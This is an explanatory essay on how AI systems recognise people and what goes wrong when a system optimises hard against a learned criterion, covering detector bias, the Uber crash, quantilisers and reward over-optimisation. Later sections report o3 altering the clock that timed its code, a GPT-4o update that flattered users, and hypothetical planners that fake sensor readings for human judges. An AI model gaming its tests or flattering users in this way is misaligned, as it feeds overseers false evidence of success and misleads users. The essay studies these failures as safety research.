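Pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than they miss adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled 20,115 pedestrians by hand as adults or children in 8,311 street pictures from four collections, then tested eight public research detectors on the pictures. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. They did significantly worse on children in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and collection. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found clearly worse results for children.

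The average miss rates also rose at night for every group:

| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The night figure for children is the least certain, because the collection taken entirely at night included only 68 children. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they take up less of the picture and so give the detector less information. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. A better test would compare children with adults who look equally tall in the picture.

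The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than news coverage suggested. In a press notice about the first version of the study, King's College London said the detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. The revised version reports an average difference of 0.44 percentage points in the other direction, which is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite other work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light, so a gap may exist in some conditions. The gap between children and adults is larger and far more consistent.

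The skin-tone results also differ by type of detector. Everyone with a skin-tone label came from one American collection, BDD100K. Four of the detectors are general ones that also find cars and traffic lights, and they missed between 3% and 8% of these people. The other four, built specifically for pedestrians, missed between 43% and 65%. Across all four collections the specialised detectors missed 34% to 45% of adults, so they did worse than usual on the American streets, while the general ones did not. One likely reason is that researchers mostly develop specialised detectors on European pictures, such as those in CityPersons, a collection from Germany. If so, the general detectors' results show that the category is not especially hard to learn, and the specialised detectors had learned a version of it that worked less well on American streets.

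Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people seen from the side, people with straight elbows, and people whose legs were straight and close together, as they are when someone stands still. They also missed more people when part of the body was hidden, especially the legs. At a threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. For the right shoulder, the difference was 7.6 points. Furniture and rubble in a burning building can hide much more of the body than a single joint.

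A good overall score can hide problems like these. The detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed nearly half the children, but only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians were children, so the overall miss rate was about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults. The study also counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so missing a man with only one hand visible would not have raised the miss rate.

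Testing more of the rare cases helps, but only slowly. Suppose a detector finds all 30 people researchers placed under debris. Its true miss rate for such people could still be almost 10%, since a detector with that miss rate would find all 30 about one time in twenty. The test would also provide little evidence of how well the detector finds people under a different kind of debris, or in smoke.

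### Smoke, heat and darkness

Smoke obstructs a thermal camera less than an ordinary one. *SmokeSeer* (2025), which describes a method for reconstructing scenes hidden by smoke, explains that smoke particles hardly scatter the long-wave infrared light that thermal cameras use. A thermal camera can therefore show a room that looks solid grey to the eye. But smoke very close to the fire can be hot enough to appear as a heat source itself, which would hide the person nearest the flames, who is in the most danger.

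A detector also has to recognise what the camera shows. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) reports a test on 968 thermal images, in which the model missed an occupant in only 12. That is 1.2% of the images, but the miss rate for occupied rooms would be higher if some of the images showed an empty room. In the failures that the study illustrates, the occupant had turned sideways or was making a gesture such as drinking, and the study attributes the misses to too little of the face being visible. The model did find other people who had turned sideways or had a hand over their face, so it did not rely only on faces, but it seems to have relied on them more than a rescuer would want. A firefighter may easily recognise a woman lying face down on the floor by her legs.

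Researchers often have to borrow training pictures from other settings. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026), which is about finding people under trees from a drone, starts with a detector trained on everyday photographs, then trains and evaluates it on thermal images collected for driver-assistance systems. This is a sensible start because labelled pictures of people lost in forests are scarce, but a good score would mainly show that the detector can find people in images taken from a car.

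*TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) is an attempt to supply more suitable examples. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt recorded people in varied poses, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night, using a colour camera, a thermal camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They argue that rescue robots need models that can cope with unusual poses and darkness. The lidar also allows the system to locate the person in the room. If detectors trained on such recordings do much better in the dark, that would be good evidence that earlier ones failed because they lacked the right examples, though recordings of people in a cool, dark room would still be a poor substitute for recordings of people in a fire.

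### The Uber crash in Tempe

A death in 2018 shows how a system can detect a person, fail to classify her, and then handle the uncertainty badly. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March that year, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact.

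The car's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the classification to predict where the object would go. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated that object as stationary. The software also used an object's tracking history, the record of where it had been, but discarded that history whenever the classification changed.

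| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
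| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, assuming she would stay where she was. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work.

Classifying Herzberg correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. It could still have predicted that she would cross from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

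When the software identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, and the operator could take over. After that, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the severity of the impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

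The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled that system in self-driving mode, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic.

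The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the system first detecting Herzberg. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, and named weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as further factors.

Recognition did fail here, since the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But it had detected something in the road more than five seconds before the crash, and her successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane. A car should avoid such an object whether it is a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. The wrong label did so much harm because the designers had made the object's predicted path depend on it. A rescue machine could make the same mistake with a shape under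 a blanket if, each time it switched between "person" and "bedding", it discarded its record of the shape's movement.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the company's operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had trained them to expect this. The situation was therefore foreseeable, but the software had no provision for it.

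Uber had changed most of this by the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The revised software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, and Volvo's braking system stayed on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it already knew about, so the result shows that it had fixed the faults behind that crash but not that it had found all the others. The crash involved a 2018 test vehicle, so it is weak evidence of how well current cars detect pedestrians.

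### Whether models group things as people do

A detector can find people without having a concept of a person that resembles ours. To compare concepts directly, researchers often use an odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model sees three things and picks the one that belongs least with the other two. Given a woman, a shop-window mannequin and a coat stand, someone judging by shape would pick the coat stand, but someone thinking about which of them is alive would pick the woman. With enough of these choices, a program can identify the features that best explain them.

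Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgments from models, covering 1,854 objects. They found that 66 dimensions accounted for the models' choices and that most were easy for people to interpret. The dimensions also corresponded well to activity in several regions of the human brain, including one that responds strongly to bodies and another that responds to faces. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers took part, models trained on pictures as well as text matched human choices more consistently. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the dimensions behind people's choices, which include one for bodies or people, one for body parts and one for animals.

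An earlier paper, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), reached a more negative conclusion. It used only 30 items and older models, so the later results may partly reflect better models. Even in the later work, Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones but "not identical". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well the concepts of a language model called LLaMA3-70B predicted which of three things people would choose as the odd one out. People often disagree about this, so the highest achievable accuracy was only about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model's accuracy was below that limit.

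The differences between how people and networks recognise things may matter more than their overall agreement. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared the features that people and image-recognition networks use. People relied mostly on what things are, while the networks relied mostly on how things look. The two approaches agree on nearly everyone in the street, because almost anything there that looks like a person is one. They could disagree about a mannequin, or about a woman so badly burned that she no longer looks much like other people.

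Models trained only on text have a different weakness. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 829 people on about 4,442 words. The models' ratings resembled the human ones for qualities such as emotion, but not for sensory qualities or bodily actions. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to its additional training on images. A rescuer depends heavily on sight and touch, so a model trained only on text would lack some of the information most useful in a fire.

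These experiments are evidence against the claim that the ordinary category of a person is hard to learn. Models learn something close to it from text and pictures, without anyone giving them a definition. But the experiments mostly concern everyday objects and do not settle the borderline cases.

### Animals and embryos

To test borderline cases, researchers have to ask about them directly. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked 17 language models whether various ways of treating animals were morally wrong. In 49% of cases, the models called it wrong to use animals for fur, compared with 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat. If the answers depended only on how much an animal's life counts, they should not have changed so much with what happened to its body afterwards. People can have reasons for treating meat and fur differently, such as thinking that food is a greater need, but the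 pattern also looks a lot like custom, which the models could have absorbed from human writing.

The answers also varied by model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which works through a problem before answering, showed 8% more moral consideration for animals than the company's chat model V3. It was also 11% less accurate at recognising speciesist statements, which treat a being as less important because of its species. The different families of models largely agreed, though, and they disagreed more about hunting and leather than about meat or fur. Every model expressed more than 90% confidence in at least 43% of its moral judgments. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may answer differently.

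The models recognise the subject correctly in each of these cases, but recognising a cow does not settle how much it matters. A system that used such answers to decide whom to rescue would act on whatever view its training happened to produce, and because its confidence would be high, its operators would have no warning that the question was disputed.

A model may decline to answer questions about embryos and fetuses. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) turned opinions from social media into questions in several languages to test whether the language affects how readily a model agrees with the opinion it is given. In one example about abortion, a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, said that reasonable people disagree and offered information instead of taking a stance. That is a reasonable reply in a conversation, but a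 machine in a burning fertility clinic cannot avoid the question this way, because staying neutral would leave the embryos in the fire.

Some researchers ask for an answer on a fixed scale instead. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) has models rate how well this statement describes their views: "Human life begins at conception, so a fetus is a person with rights". The next question replaces "fetus" with "embryo". Comparing the two answers would show whether that one word changes the model's judgment. But the statement makes two claims, that human life begins at conception and that the fetus or embryo is therefore a person. Mary Anne Warren thought that a fetus was human but not a person, so she would have had to reject the statement, giving the same answer as someone who denied both claims.

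## What happens when a system searches for the best match to its concept

Tests of person detectors use scenes that cameras happened to record, so a good result shows that the detector is accurate on the things that usually appear. A machine that uses the same ability to pursue a goal considers many possible outcomes, including some that no camera has recorded, and picks the ones that best match its concept of a person. It can therefore run into the concept's errors far more often than a test would.

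Suppose a machine considers a million ways a fire might end, and the mother is safe in 1,000 of them. Its classifier is right about whether she is safe 99.9% of the time. It accepts 999 of the 1,000 real rescues, but it also accepts 0.1% of the other 999,000 endings, which is another 999. A machine that chose at random from the accepted endings would save her only half the time. The figures are invented, but any search for what a classifier accepts will also find cases it accepts wrongly, and these make up a larger share of the results when real instances are rare.

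Choosing the highest-scoring ending can be worse than choosing at random. Real rescues look much like the examples the classifier learned from, so their scores tend to be similar. The errors are cases nobody supplied examples of, so training did not keep their scores down. If just one of the 999 errors scores higher than every real rescue, the machine will choose that one.

Economists call the general form of this problem Goodhart's law. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state it as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an extreme version, in which a system optimizes a proxy so hard that it probably leaves the range of cases where the proxy is useful. The outcome therefore depends on both how good the system's concept is and how hard the system searches. For the Outcome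 Pump, we can calculate how much the search matters.

### The Outcome Pump's arithmetic

Each time the Pump lets events run, an outcome has some ordinary probability of occurring, called its prior, *p*. The Pump then resets time with probability *r*, and after a reset everything starts again with the same odds. The final probability of an outcome is therefore proportional to

*p* × (1 − *r*).

Dividing this by the total for all outcomes gives the probability. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads gets 0.5 × 0.01 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

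For the fire, suppose that an ordinary rescue has a prior of 0.2 and that a gas explosion which throws the mother clear has a prior of one in a million. Otherwise she stays inside. The explosion moves her farthest, so the Pump never resets it. If it resets 99% of rescues, the comparison is

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for the rescue, and 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001 for the explosion,

and the rescue is 2,000 times likelier. If the Pump resets 99.9999% of rescues, the rescue's figure falls to 0.0000002 and the explosion becomes five times likelier. The two are equal at a reset rate of 99.9995%.

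The Pump also has to reset the futures in which she stays inside. The table shows the results of four wishes, again with invented priors. The last two come from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post.

| Wish | Reset rate if she is inside | Reset rate if a crew rescues her | Chance she is inside | Chance of ordinary rescue | Chance of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle distance score | 99.9% | 99% | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0.04% |
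| Steep distance score | 99.9999999% | 99.9999% | 0.07% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 100 metres away within 20 minutes | 99.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0005% |
| 100 metres away within 5 seconds | 99.9999% | No crew is that fast | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The gentle score leaves her in the fire more than a quarter of the time, so a frightened user would be tempted to make it steeper. A steeper score nearly guarantees that she leaves the building, but usually because the building explodes. The 20-minute wish does much better than either because its score stops rising at 100 metres, so throwing her farther in an explosion adds nothing. The 5-second wish has the same cap, but no ordinary way of moving her that far is fast enough.

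The same arithmetic applies to errors in the scanner. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that it wrongly reports the mother to be far away while she is still inside. The Pump relies on the scanner, so it never resets that future either. This outcome occurs about 0.4% of the time under the gentle score and 89% of the time under the steep score, because the error is ten times as likely as the explosion and scores just as well. Almost anyone who tested the scanner would accept an error rate of one in 100,000 fires, but a hard enough search would make that error the usual result.

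### The base-rate objection

The reader who suggested the two timed wishes thought Yudkowsky's post was wrong. He argued that people get rescued from burning buildings far more often than explosions hurl them out, so the Pump will cause an explosion only if explosions score much higher than rescues. He concluded that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe.

The arithmetic supports him on the explosion. The result depends on how much likelier the Pump is to keep one outcome than another, so even a reset rate with many nines need not favour the explosion much. In Yudkowsky's own example of a machine that produces money, $10 has a reset probability of 99.999999% and $100 has one of 99.99999%, so the Pump is only ten times as likely to keep the larger sum. If the rescue had the first rate and the explosion the second, the rescue would still be 20,000 times likelier. For the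 explosion to be the likelier outcome, the Pump has to be more than 200,000 times as likely to keep it as to keep a rescue. Yudkowsky says only that the reset probability falls as the mother gets farther away, not whether it falls steeply enough for that.

Another reader replied that the Pump reruns physics rather than drawing from anyone's expectations about fires, and that what happens over five minutes may depend very little on chance. If the fire engine is too far away when the user presses Enter, rerunning those minutes will not bring it closer, so the prior probability of a rescue could be astronomically small instead of 0.2. The most likely way to move her might then be a tiny local disturbance that starts a chain reaction in the gas. He admitted that he could not prove this.

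This is a good answer for some fires, but it changes what the story is about. A third reader pointed out that if the Pump draws from a strange distribution, part of the blame belongs to the distribution and not to the wish. It is also unclear that physics would favour the explosion. Small disturbances in a brain can have large effects too, so the Pump might make the mother jump. It might also corrupt its own sensors. The story doesn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky allows that a powerful enough Pump might have aliens turn up at the right moment, who would have had to set out long before the user pressed Enter.

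The objection fails for a simpler reason when a common outcome is bad. Suppose the wish is that the mother be outside the building by tomorrow morning. A crew brings her out alive with probability 0.2, and workers carry out her body after the fire with probability 0.6. The wish is already likely to be met, with a prior probability of 0.8. But the Pump keeps both outcomes, so she is dead in three out of four cases where the wish is met. Base rates protect the user from bizarre outcomes, but however restrained the search is, it will not exclude a common outcome that the wish allows.

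### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, which Yudkowsky helped to found, designed the quantiliser, a system that limits its search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. The quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random instead of taking the best.

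If the trusted distribution gives an action *a* the probability γ(*a*), the quantiliser gives it γ(*a*)/*q* if it is in the top fraction *q* and zero otherwise. *When to use quantilization* notes that a system with *q* = 1 only imitates, since it draws from the whole distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the quantiliser approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions the distribution contains.

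The safety guarantee takes two steps. Let *C*(*a*) be the harm that an action *a* does. The designers may be unable to measure this harm, but it is never negative.

1. The quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.
2. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up the results therefore gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

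With the top 10% of actions, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and with the top 1% it is at most 100 times. The bound holds even for harms that the designers never thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of the plans that trained fire crews would make, and one in a billion of those plans would blow up the building. A quantiliser using the top 1% would choose an explosion at most once in ten million fires, even if explosions scored highest. In that case, a maximiser choosing from the same plans would blow up the building every time.

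A similar bound applies to the Pump. It can multiply an outcome's probability by no more than the average number of runs it needs before it keeps one. With the 20-minute wish it needs about five runs, so the explosion becomes at most about five times as likely. With the steep score it needs about 830,000. The commenter had quantilisers in mind in his objection, and comparing the Pump to them is fair as long as the wish is easy to satisfy.

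The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one crew plan in 50 gets a firefighter killed, a bound of 100 times that risk guarantees nothing. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores, and when they have to choose repeatedly. If a rescue takes ten decisions in a row and the system samples from the top 10% at each one, the factors of 10 multiply to ten billion. Choosing once among complete ten-step plans would bring the factor back to 10, but the designers would then need a trustworthy distribution of whole plans.

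A quantiliser can also miss good plans. If only one crew in 1,000 would think of using the neighbour's scaffolding, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% would use it at most one time in ten, however good the idea was. It would never find a plan that no crew would think of. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build. It is still useful for thinking about the fire, because it separates the quality of the score from how hard the system searches for a high one.

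### Grace's argument from faces

All these calculations assume that the score is fixed and flawed, but a learned score might have no flaw worth worrying about. Katja Grace (2022) made this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, against Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. His examples remove one component of human values completely. Without boredom, for instance, the best possible future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that human faces could equally be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet systems that learn to produce faces don't leave out the nose.

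She pointed to a website that shows a new machine-generated face each time it loads. Almost none of the faces were blatantly wrong, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. An adult writing down human values from memory can leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory can leave out the nose. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after machines began to learn such things from data.

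Grace's argument works well against the distance score in the 2007 story, since a system that had learned what rescues are like from thousands of real ones would be unlikely to overlook whether the mother was alive. She adds that she can't describe a disastrous set of values so close to human values that a system could have learned it from plenty of data.

One critic answered that a face generator would give a very different result if someone asked it for the most face-like thing possible. The exchange that followed was mainly about what this request means, because the kind of system behind the website has two parts. A generator turns random numbers into pictures. During training, a separate network called a discriminator labels each picture as real or generated, and the generator learns to produce pictures that get labeled as real. The website shows pictures generated from random numbers,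 so the faces are typical.

A commenter took the request to mean the generator's most typical face. He set all the random numbers to zero, the centre of their range, and got a normal human face. Others replied that the critic instead meant the picture that gets the highest score from a network that judges faces. A writer who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one, and a machine that searches for the best outcome needs a score that stays reliable for the highest-scoring options.

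### Images that maximise a score

Researchers have looked for the pictures that image classifiers score highest. In 2015 engineers at Google adjusted images step by step to get the highest possible score for "dumbbell" from a network. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, each with a muscular arm attached, apparently because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting one. The network's concept of a dumbbell included part of a person, and nobody could have learned this from its accuracy on ordinary photographs of dumbbells.

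In the same year Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published images that look like static or wavy stripes to people, but that a leading classifier labelled as familiar objects and animals with over 99% confidence. They then retrained networks with such images included under a new, separate label. This hardly helped with a network that read handwritten digits. A new search found other meaningless images that scored just as high, so the researchers had the same problem as the user who keeps adding exceptions to a wish. Retraining helped more with a network trained on a large collection of photographs, where such images became much harder to find. People can also exploit such errors by designing images or objects to mislead a detector.

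These experiments searched without requiring the result to look like a photograph. A defender of Grace's argument proposed that a machine could plan the way image generators work, by combining a model of what is typical with a score for what is good. It would then draw from plans that are both good and plausible, so it would never produce a plan equivalent to static. Critics accepted that this works for faces but argued that it gives up some quality to get typicality. One of them predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a face score guided it, but he offered no test of this. If he is right, the method should work better for a house fire, where good rescues resemble past ones, than for a task nobody has ever done.

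Replacing the learned score with human judges would not solve the problem, because they can judge only what they see. A panel watching the lawn through a camera might approve a mannequin in a blanket if it looked enough like a rescued woman. A capable planner could arrange a false reading deliberately, whereas the machine in the wrong-scanner case needed luck to get one.

### Learned scores and tests in practice

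Developers of language models face the same problem, because they often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In a 2022 study that Kovarik and colleagues cite, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this kind of optimization goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce such answers.

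The large model's rating rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the researchers drew many answers and picked the highest-scoring one, the large model's rating roughly followed

*R* = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the original model's, and *a* and *b* are constants. The rating peaks when *d* is *a*/2*b*. By the time *d* is twice that, the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models with more training data did better, so improving the concept helps, but it raises the peak without removing the decline. The whole study used a model in place of people, so it shows how one learned score comes apart from another.

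A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign of a helpful answer, but it becomes less reliable when a model is trained to get as many as possible.

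Agents can also raise a score by interfering with the test. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had instead altered the clock that timed it. METR found similar behaviour in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. It suggested that this was because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. The altered clock gave a false reading, like the scanner that wrongly places the mother outside, but in this case the agent caused the false reading itself.

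These failures are easier to find than a subtle error in a concept of a person, because somebody can check whether a program is faster. They also show less about concepts than they may seem to, because nothing suggests that o3 misunderstood what "faster" means. The test rewarded a number on a clock, and the agent found a way to change that number.

### Samplers and maximisers

A language model in its simplest form is a sampler. It writes by drawing one word after another from probabilities that it learned from human text, so most of what it produces is the sort of thing a person might have written. Training against a reward changes those probabilities. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the ideal result of that training gives each answer a probability proportional to

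*p* × *e*<sup>*s*/*k*</sup>,

where *p* is its probability in the original model, *s* is its score, and *k* is the strength of the penalty. This is the Outcome Pump's formula with *e*<sup>*s*/*k*</sup> in place of 1 − *r*.

Suppose an ordinary answer has a prior probability of 0.2, and a bizarre one has a prior probability of one in a million but scores one point higher. When *k* is 0.1, the extra point multiplies the odds of the bizarre answer over the ordinary one by about 22,000, which still leaves the ordinary answer about 9 times as likely. When *k* is 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the bizarre answer becomes about 2,400 times as likely as the ordinary one. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows why a model can behave well under moderate training and oddly under slightly more. Some developers omit the penalty when they train models to reason.

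Grace doubts that the market will push systems all the way to maximising. Perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computing, so real systems fall short of it, on a range that runs from thermostats through people to something more single-minded. A machine built from a huge number of reflexes could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. If harder optimisation brings worse side effects, the people who pay for these systems have a reason to limit it. She concedes that they may still go further than is good for everyone else, because they don't bear all of the harm themselves.

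Her argument is plausible for side effects that customers notice. It is weaker where searching harder makes a system look better, as when a coding agent passes every test. Current agents lie between the two extremes. They draw their ideas from a distribution that people largely shaped, but training has shifted it towards high scores. Many agents also now make repeated attempts at a task and keep whatever passes the test.

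Kovarik and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a system can optimise without limit. They state the hypothesis that virtually any goal pursued to that extreme would lead to human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. One premise of the argument they examine is that concepts such as "humans" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics, so they require that any model used to assess the argument not treat such concepts as basic. The table of wishes above is too simple by that standard because it lists "ordinary rescue" as a ready-made outcome, whereas a real machine would have to work out from its sensors whether a rescue had happened. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much optimisation it would take to cause extinction, which anybody building a rescue machine would need to know.

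A builder could limit how much the machine searches. If the machine drew 20 plans of the kind fire crews make and carried out the one it rated highest, no plan could become more than 20 times as likely as it was among the crews. If it drew a million, a plan considered by only one crew in a million would turn up in about 63% of fires, and the machine would carry it out whenever it scored highest.

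## Recognising a person and having the person's safety as a goal

Limiting a search makes a bad goal criterion less dangerous without improving it. A system that has learned a lot about people may already contain a better criterion. Whether that helps the mother depends on three separate claims: first, that the system has learned what a rescue is, so that something in it distinguishes a survivor on the lawn from a corpse there; second, that people can extract this distinction and use it as a goal criterion; and third, that the system acts on the criterion when it chooses what to do.

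A system can encode what counts as a rescue without anyone being able to get a judgement from it. Suppose engineers train a machine to predict where firefighters will move next. It learns that they stay with a casualty who is breathing and move on from one who is clearly dead, so it must distinguish between the two. But its only output is a set of predicted paths on a floor plan, so nobody can describe a course of action to it and find out whether that would count as a rescue.

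Extraction can also succeed without affecting what the system does. Suppose the engineers build a second program that reads a plan and reports whether everyone would be safe. It rejects the explosion, the fall from the window and the deaths of the twelve firemen. If nobody connects it to the Outcome Pump, the Pump still selects outcomes by distance and the building still explodes.

Behaving well doesn't always depend on having a criterion that others can extract, though. A dog can drag a child away from a fire without having a criterion that anybody could read, and a language model can follow an instruction sensibly even if nobody has found out how it represents the instruction's purpose.

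### Loosemore's objection

An obvious objection to the burning-building example is that a machine clever enough to blow up a gas main on purpose would also understand that nobody wanted it to. Richard Loosemore made this objection to similar stories in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to a 2012 New Yorker article in which Gary Marcus imagined a computer that puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip because its goal is to maximise human pleasure. Loosemore calls such scenarios logically incoherent because the machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that kindness might mean doing something to people violently against their will. He argues that if a person suggested this, most others would take it as a sign of insanity.

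In the longer essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore traces the mistake to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which is that a machine can never suspect its own reasoning once it has reached a conclusion. He argues that a machine as intelligent as its makers would know that abstract words have vague boundaries, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to cut a search short. It should therefore treat a bizarre conclusion as a probable error. In the fire, it would notice that blowing up the building conflicted with nearly everything it knew about people who shout for help, and would reconsider.

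He also thought the frightening stories depended on one design, in which a system reasons from explicit statements and maximises a single number. He preferred designs in which a great many weak constraints influence every decision at once, so that no single statement can make the whole system go wrong. He argued that people think this way, so his preferred design had about seven billion working examples and the other had none. Today's neural networks resemble his design more than the one he criticised, although developers train them to raise a numerical score.

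Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* restates the argument of Loosemore's paper, which Sotala says he understood only after long discussions on Facebook. He imagines a programmer training an AI on harder and harder requests, first to put the red block on the green block, then to turn off the lights, then to write a sonnet. The programmer asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, and the AI answers that it wouldn't scan. The AI needs a lot of context to understand that question. An AI that ignored context so completely that it responded to "make people happy" by giving them dopamine would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when the programmer asked it to move the block.

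Sotala accepts this criticism, but he still finds the stories useful for beginners who think one simple English rule would make an AI safe. He separates two claims that he thinks an earlier MIRI paper confused. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can do great harm without malice, merely by not caring about something people care about. The Difficulty Thesis is that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is very hard, even for people who take strong precautions. The dopamine story supports the Indifference Thesis but not the Difficulty Thesis, because an AI that interpreted its goals so literally would not have passed its tests. The same is true of the burning building, because the Pump is indifferent to the mother's life but nobody tested it or tried to teach it anything.

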